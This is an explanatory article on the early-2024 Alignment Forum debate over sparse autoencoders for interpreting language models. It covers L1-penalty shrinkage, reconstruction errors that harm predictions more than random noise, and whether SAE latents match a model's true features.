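# The early 2024 Alignment Forum debate over sparse autoencoder methods

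## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it was scored in early 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions that people can interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by working out what their parts compute. Two papers in 2023 reported promising results from SAEs on small models. In a series of posts in February and March 2024, writers questioned the significance of those results. They asked whether the training penalty distorts what an SAE detects, whether the model itself uses the SAE's directions, and why the SAE's errors do so much damage.

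The posts appeared on the Alignment Forum, a public website for technical research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger discussion site, and most of the comments are on the LessWrong copies. Benjamin Wright's *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, since retitled *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, appeared on 16 February 2024. Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* followed on 22 February, and Wes Gurnee's *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* on 29 March.

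### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models in this debate are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input. Most layers also contain a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, in which each neuron outputs a single number.

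A neuron in such a model can sometimes be named by looking at the text on which it fires, but more often it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream is no easier to interpret. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, see little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

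The leading explanation is superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own slightly overlapping direction. Overlapping features interfere when they are active together, but if each feature is rare, this seldom happens, and the extra capacity outweighs the interference. The model becomes harder to interpret, however, because each neuron takes part in many features.

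If superposition is right, we should look for more directions than there are dimensions, with only a few active on any token. Bricken and colleagues call the directions a model really uses its "true features". They and other early writers also use "feature" for a unit of the SAE, which more or less assumes that the units match the true features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) keeps "feature" for concepts a person could interpret and calls the SAE's units "latents". "Latent" is the safer word because it means only a hidden unit with a direction attached, which may or may not match anything in the model.

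### From activation to reconstruction

An SAE has one hidden layer. It takes in an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, turns it into the strengths of $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually several times $n$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from those strengths alone. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the first half, the encoder, is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$ from the activation. For each latent, it then measures how far the remainder extends along that latent's detection direction (a row of the matrix $W_e$) and adds a bias, which can act as a threshold. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. In a well-trained SAE, nearly all the latents are exactly zero on any given token, and the few that are nonzero are called "active" on that token.

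The second half, the decoder, adds up the active latents' directions in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

If only latents 12 and 407 are active, at strengths 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the offset plus three times $d_{12}$ plus half of $d_{407}$. In principle, anyone who knows what those two directions mean can interpret the activation.

Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder, so that each latent's detection direction was also its decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues let the two directions differ, as did Bloom and Wright in 2024. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) explains why that makes sense. If two decoder directions lie 60 degrees apart, an activation that contains only the first, at strength 1, still projects onto the second at strength 0.5. An encoder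 that used the decoder directions for detection would therefore wrongly activate the second latent. Tilting that latent's detection direction away from the first decoder direction removes the false activation. In Nanda's SAE, the detection and decoder directions of a typical latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity small on average over many activations:

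$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total strength of the SAE's latents multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Some implementations average the squared error over coordinates and others sum it, so values of $\lambda$ from different papers can't be compared directly. The decoder directions must all have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve its penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$.

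Researchers want to minimize the number of active latents, not their total strength. But gradient descent, which trains the network by small steps downhill, can't use this count directly. Making a latent slightly weaker doesn't change the count until the latent switches off, so there is no slope to follow. The L1 penalty does provide a slope, because a small cut in an active latent's strength lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the latent is strong or close to zero. This pushes a latent that does little for the reconstruction all the way to zero. A penalty on the square of the strength would push less and less as a latent approached zero, leaving many latents weakly active.

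The penalty is an imperfect substitute for the count of active latents. It is ten times as large for a latent at strength 10 as for one at strength 1, though each adds one to the count. This difference causes feature suppression, the shrinkage that Wright measured.

The choice of $\lambda$ also matters. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested the method on artificial activations built from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. The SAE recovered the directions when $\lambda$ was within a range almost a factor of ten wide. When $\lambda$ was too low, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well but get the directions wrong, so good reconstruction did not prove that it had found the right directions, even in this toy case.

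### The scores

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an SAE against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, like test loss elsewhere in machine learning, but had "yet to find anything satisfactory", so researchers used several imperfect measures.

The two scores that are easiest to compute correspond to the two terms of the loss. Reconstruction error is the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Papers usually report it as a mean square or as the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A higher $\lambda$ lowers L0 but worsens the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found a smooth tradeoff curve with no sharp bend, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse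 parts.

Reconstruction error counts equal-sized mistakes in all directions equally, but a small mistake along a direction that later layers depend on can affect the model's predictions more than a large one elsewhere. To test for this with patching, a researcher runs the model on some text, replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the predictions with those of the unmodified model.

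The comparison can use cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss rises by 0.3, the geometric mean of this probability falls by about a quarter. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss.

KL divergence compares the whole distribution. With $P$ the original model's next-token probabilities and $Q$ the patched model's, it is

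$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\, \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

summed over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two agree completely. The patched model could give the correct token the same probability as before and rearrange all the others; the loss would not move, and the KL divergence would. Gurnee reported both.

A raw rise in loss is hard to judge, so researchers often rescale it against the damage from wiping out the activation altogether:

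$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the unmodified model's loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction patched in, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activation set to all zeros. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0. *SAEBench* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use this formula.

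This score overstates how well an SAE preserves the model's performance. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, which rises to 11 when the activation is zeroed and to 3.8 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces it. The score is 90 percent, yet the typical probability of the correct token has dropped by more than half. Bricken and colleagues warned that zeroing may be "an especially bad baseline" and treated their percentages as overestimates. Nanda's replication recovered 92 percent by this measure, but replacing the activation with its average value, which carries no information about the text, recovered 25 percent.

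These numbers don't measure whether a person can understand the latents. To test that, Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team rate neurons and latents, without knowing which were which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The scale rewarded a specific explanation that fitted both the text on which the unit fired and the tokens it made more likely. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even form a guess, while the median latent scored 12. The gap is large, but it comes from one rater and 162 units.

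Automated rating can cover more latents. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages on which a latent fired strongly and write a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. A latent described as firing on the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the latents scored higher than neurons and older decomposition methods, clearly in the early layers but hardly at all in the last.

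These ratings already warranted caution. Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a transformer whose weights they had randomly shuffled, and its latents had a higher median automated score than the real model's, largely because many of them fired on one particular token and were easy to describe. Human ratings still favoured the real model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) has since found similar scores for trained and random models across a wide range of sizes.

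### The 2023 papers and the GPT-2 small release

Both 2023 papers built on the toy result of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who were then at the AI company Conjecture. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Besides the ratings, they tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. They used sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something, and edited latents to shift its answer towards the one it would give for a different name. This took fewer edits than with principal components, a standard way of splitting data into directions. They also reported the method's main weakness, which was that patching the reconstruction into layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised perplexity from 25 to 40, a rise in loss of about 0.47.

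Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a simpler model in detail, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. One of their best-known examples is a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active. Removing this latent from the activation made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and no single neuron served the same function. The SAE they studied most had 4,096 latents and recovered 79 percent of the loss, while one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 percent.

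Outsiders could not easily check such claims on a familiar multilayer model until 2 February 2024, when Joseph Bloom published *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. GPT-2 small is an old, weak model that interpretability researchers know well. Bloom trained 12 SAEs on its 768-dimensional residual stream, one at the input to each layer. Each SAE had 32 latents per dimension, or about 25,000 in total, and took about three hours to train. With one SAE patched in at a time, the model's loss was between 3.3 and 3.6, compared with its normal 3.3.

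| Input to layer | L0 | Loss after patching (normally 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 3.48 |
| 6 | 50 | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71 | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59 | 3.57 |

L0 grows partly because of the training setup. Activation vectors get longer in later layers, and doubling their length quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 penalty. Bloom used the same $\lambda$ for every layer, so the sparsity penalty had less relative weight in later layers.

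Bloom called the reconstruction scores "pretty good". Commenters soon disputed whether the loss figures were right and whether a rise of up to 0.3 was small. Gurnee ran most of the March experiments on these 12 SAEs.

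## Why putting the reconstruction back into the model harms its predictions

Cunningham et al. and Bloom both found that a model predicts worse when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its original activations. Wright and his co-author Lee Sharkey traced part of this damage to feature suppression, or shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty weakens the latents' activations.

### How the L1 penalty weakens latents

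Suppose an SAE has a single latent whose direction is already right, and the matching feature has strength $g$ whenever it appears. Let $a$ be the strength the SAE assigns to it. Wright and Sharkey averaged the squared error over the $d$ coordinates of the activation, so on a token where the feature appears the loss is

$$\frac{(a-g)^2}{d} + c\,a,$$

where $c$ is the penalty coefficient. Near $a = g$ the squared error is almost flat, so lowering $a$ slightly costs next to nothing in reconstruction, while the penalty falls at a constant rate. The SAE therefore always gains by going somewhat below $g$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact amount:

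$$a = g - \frac{cd}{2}.$$

Wright and Sharkey used $c = 0.002$ on Pythia-70M, where $d = 512$, so every latent should lose 0.512. A feature of strength 5 is reduced by about a tenth, to 4.49, and a feature of strength 1 by about half. A feature of strength 0.4 never fires, because the formula gives a negative number and ReLU turns it into zero. How often a feature appears should make no difference, since a rarer feature contributes proportionally less to both terms of the training loss.

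To test whether real SAEs behave this way, they trained one with 2,048 latents on the output of each of Pythia-70M's six layers and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90 percent as long as the originals.

Wright and Sharkey then tried to repair the SAEs after training. They gave each latent a multiplier, dropped the L1 penalty, and trained the multipliers and the decoder a little further while keeping the encoder frozen. The encoder determines which latents fire on which tokens, and when they trained it as well, the SAEs lost much of their sparsity. Lasso regression has the same problem because it also puts an L1 penalty on its coefficients, and one of the remedies statisticians use is likewise to refit the selected variables without the penalty.

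| Layer | Output length / input length, before | After | Perplexity when patched, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 93.8 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73.2 | 61.3 |

Averaged over the layers, the repair reduced the squared error by about 9 percent and the perplexity gap between the patched and original models by 24 percent. Training the multipliers and the offset with the directions fixed reduced them by 6 and 16 percent. So suppression is real and partly fixable, but about three quarters of the perplexity gap remained after the better repair.

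Unlike the other layers, the last layer had reconstructions with the right average length before the repair, but the repair still lowered perplexity by 12 points. Reconstructions can evidently have the right overall length even when individual latents are too weak or too strong, or point slightly the wrong way.

The theory also failed one of its tests. Wright and Sharkey looked at how much the repair had scaled up each latent in layer 5. Weak latents needed more scaling, as the formula predicts (a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of strength). But frequent latents also needed more, though they had expected no relationship. The correlation with frequency was 0.79, and still 0.65 when they held strength constant. Regression dilution, in which noise in the encoder's input lowers the strengths it learns, also depends on frequency, but they expected it to affect rare latents most, and retraining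 the decoder could not have fixed it. The theory may fail here because its derivation treats each feature as if no others were active, which is least true of latents that fire often.

### Designs that avoid the penalty's bias

The L1 penalty is useful for deciding which latents to use, but not for setting their strengths. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separated the two jobs. In a Gated SAE, each latent has a gate that outputs one or zero, and a separate estimate of strength that counts only when the gate outputs one. Both use the same detection direction but have their own scale and bias. The penalty applies only to the gate. Because the gate's output has no slope for training to follow, the researchers penalised its input instead, and added a second reconstruction term to keep that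 input informative.

On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for a comparable reconstruction. They showed almost no shrinkage on the models where Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured it. Raters who did not know which kind of SAE a latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable. The paper also gives evidence that rescaling an ordinary SAE is not enough, because the penalty can worsen the SAE's directions as well as lower its strengths. This agrees with Wright and Sharkey, who got better results by retraining the whole decoder.

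Two later designs drop the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. It penalizes the number of active latents, and because that number has no usable slope, training uses an approximate one. A Gated SAE with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE but is trained differently.

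Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, were still about 10 percent shorter than the original activations. That is not much better than Wright and Sharkey's figures. If an SAE misses part of an activation, and the missing part is perpendicular to the rest, the reconstruction is shorter even if no penalty shrinks it. For example, a reconstruction that captures 81 percent of the squared length is 90 percent as long as the original. Some of the shortfall in Pythia-70M may therefore have come from missing features rather than suppression. Wright and Sharkey raised this possibility themselves to explain why their repair did not fully restore the lengths.

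*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a theory paper presented at ICLR 2026, describes a kind of shrinkage that the penalty does not cause. It leaves the penalty out, assumes that the model stores its features in certain regular overlapping arrangements, and shows that no SAE can then do better than one that uses the model's own feature directions for both encoding and decoding. Even this SAE gets the features' strengths wrong when overlapping features are active together.

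In the simplest example from Cui and colleagues, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own axis, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another axis and partly cancel, leaving 0.2. The SAE assigns the three features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature appears weaker than the first even though it is the strongest. Full recovery is guaranteed only as features become so rare that effectively no two are active at once. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to the coordinates where features overlap most.

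This limits interpretation more than it explains the damage from patching. In the example, the SAE's reconstruction is perfect, so patching it in would do no harm. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same activation, so every later layer would compute the same output in both cases.

### Gurnee's comparison with random errors

If suppression explains only part of the harm, the size of the errors may explain the rest. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens of text. He measured how far the SAE's reconstruction was from each activation, then replaced the activation with a random point at the same distance. If only the size of the error mattered, the random point and the reconstruction would harm the model's predictions equally.

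In the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the SAE's reconstruction as for the random point, depending on the layer. The gap in loss was similar. The whole distribution had shifted, so the gap was not due to a few extreme tokens. Gurnee called the errors "pathological" and proposed reporting KL divergence, alongside this random baseline, for every new SAE. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. He had expected a smaller gap there, since replacing one layer's attention output changes much less than replacing the sum of everything the model has computed so far.

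To test whether suppression caused the harm, Gurnee isolated the effect of length. When he shortened the original activation to the length of the SAE's reconstruction without changing its direction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the original's length slightly increased the KL divergence. It isn't surprising that length alone hardly matters, because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer, so the harm must come from the direction of the error.

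Wright pointed out in the comments that this control rules out only uniform suppression. If some latents lose a larger share of their strength than others, the direction of the reconstruction also changes, and restoring its length doesn't undo that. Gurnee accepted the distinction. Wright's own results suggested that uneven suppression was the more important kind. Still, the best repair on Pythia-70M removed about a quarter of the perplexity gap. An improvement of that size in GPT-2 would leave more than half of the excess that Gurnee measured, even at the layer with the smallest ratio.

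Errors might also build up across a passage, since an SAE might make the same mistake at every token, while random errors at different tokens are independent and may partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee patched only the 32nd token of each passage and measured the effect on predictions at that token and later ones. All the KL divergences fell, but the SAE's was still more than twice the random one at the patched token. The same was true at the next token in all but one layer.

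The damage varied a great deal around these averages. For single tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. If a token's reconstruction did a lot of damage at one layer, it tended to do so at other layers too. The damage was unrelated to how common the token was.

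### Whether random noise was a fair comparison

Gurnee had doubts about the baseline from the start, because real activations don't spread evenly over all directions. He imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions in which activations occupy only 500 and the model mostly ignores the rest. A random error would have, on average, half its squared length in the ignored dimensions, while an SAE trained on real activations would make little error there. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's size, so this alone would make the SAE's KL divergence about twice that of a random error of the same size.

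He also suggested that the penalty might discourage the SAE from representing features that are active nearly all the time. For instance, GPT-2 small's information about a token's position in the text takes up about 20 dimensions, so an SAE needs about 20 active latents to reproduce it accurately. Leaving out such a feature might harm the model's predictions more than reproducing every feature with a little noise. He also thought that the SAEs might have needed more training, or that some features might not be directions.

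Jake Mendel, an interpretability researcher, replied that large damage might be a sign that the SAE was working. He based this on a theory of how networks compute with features in superposition, in which later layers measure how far an activation extends along many different directions. Since those directions overlap, every measurement contains some interference, and the model has to filter it out, for example by treating small values as zero. A random error is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so it barely affects each measurement. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random error of length 5 typically changes each measurement by about 0.2, perhaps too little to get past the filter. An error of the same length along a single feature's direction changes that feature's measurement by 5. An SAE that had found the right directions but got the strengths slightly wrong would make errors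 along feature directions, and these would do more damage than random errors of the same length.

Mendel said that he was very unsure and had thought about it for less than ten minutes. His explanation assumed that the SAE's directions were correct, which was in dispute. Gurnee liked the argument but replied that it predicts too much regularity. If it were right, the SAE's reconstruction should nearly always harm predictions more than the random points do, and the random points should differ little from one another. In his plots, the harm from many reconstructions was well within the range for random points.

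In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) later tested the error-correction idea without SAEs. They found that a small random push to a real activation changes GPT-2's output less than the same push to a made-up activation with matching statistics, so real activations seem to sit on plateaus that absorb small errors. A commenter noted that a model that works well on its usual inputs could show this too, with or without superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel also found that a push towards another real activation takes effect sooner than a push towards a made-up one, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result because of follow-up work on the baseline.

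The follow-up, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), first identifies a flaw in the earlier test. Pushing an activation $x$ towards a target $t$ means moving it in the direction $t - x$, which partly erases the original activation, and erasing information does more damage than adding something new. For a fairer baseline, Lee and Heimersheim used a direction that does not include $x$. They drew two random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, scaled the difference between them to the required length, and added it to $x$. The resulting error lies mostly along directions in which real activations vary. A second version used the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. If activations are sums of feature directions plus a constant offset, the offset cancels out and this difference is also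 a sum of feature directions.

When they repeated Gurnee's experiment with evenly spread noise, they reproduced the gap he had found. Most of it disappeared with either of the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values did almost exactly as much damage as the covariance-matched errors, but the match varied considerably at other layers. Daniel Lee's forum version does not settle whether this variation comes from the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves.

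Gurnee's first suspicion therefore accounts for most of the gap, at least at layer 6. The test also counts somewhat against Mendel's explanation. If he were right, differences between real activations should concentrate on a limited number of features and so do more damage than normally distributed noise with the same covariance, but the two baselines were nearly equal. The patched model's predictions are still exactly as bad as before. The SAE's errors now look about as harmful as mixing in a little of the difference between two unrelated tokens' activations, which is not a high standard for a tool meant to preserve what the model represents.

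It is less clear whether latents affect the model's output more than covariance alone would suggest. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the directions of single latents, and every SAE's latents changed the output more than evenly spread noise did. Whether they also changed it more than the covariance-matched baseline depended on the SAE. Sparser SAEs had directions with stronger effects, and SAEs trained end to end on the model's output did no better than ordinary ones.

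In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of latents and pushed real activations towards them in steps of length 0.5. The model's final layer changed most sharply after about 41 steps when the target was a real activation, and after 52 when it was a random vector with matching covariance. It took about 50 steps when the target was built from latents that fired about as often as the original ones, and 43 when the angles between those latents were also realistic. This suggests that latents carry information that covariance misses, and that their arrangement matters. But pushing an activation towards a target also subtracts part of the original, which Lee and Heimersheim objected to.

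### How much of the error is predictable

Another way to test whether SAE errors are systematic is to try to predict them. Engels and colleagues did this with JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which are much larger than GPT-2 small. They fitted a linear map from the original activation to the SAE's error vector on 150,000 activations, then tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, and often about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance explained.

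This result fits the idea that SAEs omit some features altogether, because an SAE that consistently leaves out certain directions makes errors that are a linear function of its input. Random noise would not be predictable. Shrinkage would be, but the predicted error would then point along the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1 instead of the observed value of about 0.5.

The remaining, nonlinear part of the error may be harder to remove. At the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 shrank the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. If that trend continues, adding latents will not remove it. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the other, and its latents were somewhat less interpretable.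 The nonlinear part therefore probably contains fewer features that a bigger SAE could still learn, though both differences are small.

A better method of choosing latents and their strengths, with the same decoder, reduced the total error slightly and the nonlinear part hardly at all. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Gurnee had similarly found that some tokens were difficult at several layers.

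Neither part of the error was especially harmful for its size. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction before patching it into the model, the loss improved roughly in proportion to how much of the error this restored, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more.

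## Whether the directions found are the model's own features

An SAE could reconstruct an activation perfectly using directions that aren't the model's own features. Demian Till raised this problem in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* He used "true feature" loosely, for a direction that meets three conditions. It encodes one fairly specific quantity, such as the model's confidence that some concept is present. It has a causal role, so switching it on or off changes the model's output in a way that makes sense. And it is atomic, so adding two true features doesn't generally produce another one.

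Only the last condition rules out latents that combine features. Suppose a model stores "red" and "square" separately, and an SAE has a latent for "red square". That latent fires on something easy to name, and removing it changes the output in a sensible way, so it meets the first two conditions without being a true feature.

### Why sparsity rewards combinations

Till's example has three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often appear together, while feature 3 is rare. Someone interpreting the model would want one latent per feature, but the SAE can instead use one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and one for the pair. It then never needs two latents at once for features 1 and 2, but it has none left for feature 3.

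Till gave no figures, so these are only an illustration. Let the features be perpendicular, each of strength 1, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the squared error summed over dimensions. As two latents, the pair has a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing midway between them covers both at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. Because of shrinkage, a latent tracking a feature of strength $g$ settles at $g - 0.05$ and adds $0.1g - 0.0025$ to the loss. The pair therefore costs 0.195 as two latents and 0.139 as one, which saves 0.056 each time it appears. Feature 3 costs 0.0975 with its own latent and 1 without, so dropping it costs 0.9025 each time it appears. The SAE gains by dropping feature 3 if the pair is more than

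$$\frac{0.9025}{0.056} \approx 16$$

times as common.

Halving $\lambda$ roughly doubles that threshold, but Till doubted that any setting would avoid combinations and still keep the latents sparse. More latents would make room for feature 3, unless the SAE used them for further combinations, such as one for each common ratio of feature 1 to feature 2. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid the L1 penalty, but their training favors combinations at least as strongly, because merging two latents halves the number that are active while cutting their total strength by only 29 percent.

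One commenter asked whether a one-layer encoder could distinguish two features occurring together from either one alone. Another gave weights that do this when the features' strengths are fixed. The latent for feature 1 alone subtracts feature 2 from its input, so the two cancel when both are present. The latent for the pair has a threshold that neither feature reaches alone.

### Two readings of feature splitting

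Till thought that Bricken and colleagues' SAEs already showed this. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one as an SAE gets wider. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the true features are even more numerous and specific, and that a narrow SAE summarizes them.

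On Till's reading, the model has separate features for "the", mathematical prose and topology. A narrow SAE has room for the common combination of "the" with mathematics, and a wide one has enough latents to represent the rarer combination of all three. Both readings predict clusters of latents with similar directions. One commenter found such clusters in Bloom's SAE for layer 10 of GPT-2 small, where the nearest and 100th-nearest neighbours of a typical latent were both much closer than they would be among random directions.

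To separate the two readings, Till proposed adding a penalty on overlapping decoder directions to the training loss, such as

$$\sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

Till's penalty on overlap between latents' directions assumes that a model would keep its features nearly perpendicular to limit interference. Latents for "the" in topology and "the" in algebra overlap because both contain "the", so the penalty would push the SAE towards separate latents for "the" and for each subject. If true features overlap a lot, the penalty should make reconstruction much worse. Till also suggested checking whether an ordinary SAE's direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly a sum of the penalized SAE's directions for "the" and for mathematical prose.

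The sum takes a lot of compute, since an SAE as wide as Bloom's has about 300 million pairs of latents. A commenter tried a related penalty, built from the average and the largest cosines, on a smaller SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on the MLP output of a one-layer model. The SAE had a reconstruction score of 0.846 at an L0 of about 17 without the penalty, and 0.828 at an L0 of about 18 with it. The penalty lowered the reconstruction score only slightly in this one quick experiment, but the commenter didn't check whether the new latents were any more atomic.

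Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, credited Till with proposing orthogonality as a criterion but noted that he had neither formalized nor tested it. They derived a limit on how much the directions in an SAE need to overlap. For an SAE the size of Bloom's, the limit is a cosine of about 0.51. The decoders of published SAEs often exceeded the limit, but the measure uses only the pair of directions that overlap most, so a single near-duplicate is enough for an SAE to fail.

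### A toy model with known features

In March 2024 Evan Anders and three colleagues tested Till's argument on a toy network, where they knew the features because they had made the data. Each input had one feature from each of two pairs, as a picture might have one colour and one shape. The network had to store these four features in two dimensions. It put the features in each pair at opposite ends of an axis, with the two axes perpendicular.

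The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, where each diagonal represents a pair of features. When the two features in an input always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found any of the four original directions. When the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. When Anders and colleagues then made three quarters of the inputs contain a single feature, more SAEs found the original directions, but not reliably.

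They also tried two versions of Till's penalty, but neither helped. The four diagonals are perpendicular or opposite to one another, just as the four original directions are, so the penalty is the same for both sets.

Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, objected that the pairs were the natural axes of the data. In the first dataset, the equal strengths put every point on a diagonal, so an SAE that learned the diagonals had described the data correctly. He made the same argument about the second dataset, where the points fill a square evenly, although such points vary equally in every direction and no axes stand out. The diagonals still have a lower L1 penalty, with an average total strength of 0.94 compared with 1 for the original axes.

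Anders agreed that the features in the first dataset weren't the intended ones and that the SAE "isn't really learning 'composed features'". Anders also accepted Chan's explanation of the second result and concluded that two sets of paired features were not the best way to study the problem. Till pointed out that many of the SAEs had failed even to minimize their training loss. The experiment also had no rare features, so it couldn't test his claim that an SAE would sacrifice them.

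### The OthelloGPT test

Another experiment from the same month used OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Earlier work had shown that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, can read the board from the model's activations. The probes classify each square as empty, holding the current player's piece or holding the opponent's. Leaving out the four central squares, where the probes did less well, this gives 180 known board-state features for an SAE to find.

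The SAE had 1,024 latents and took layer 6 activations as input. A latent counted as a match for a feature if it ranked a random board with that feature above a random board without it more than 90 percent of the time. Only 9 of the 180 features had a match, and all 9 were for empty squares. Some of the other latents were interpretable in a different way, such as one that fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white pieces.

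Joseph Bloom replied that "you don't get to pick the ontology". He saw no clear reason to expect latents to classify single squares as the probes do. In an argument close to Till's, he also expected the L1 penalty to produce latents for "A and B" and "A and not B" instead of A, even if the model represents A. If so, small groups of latents should classify squares well.

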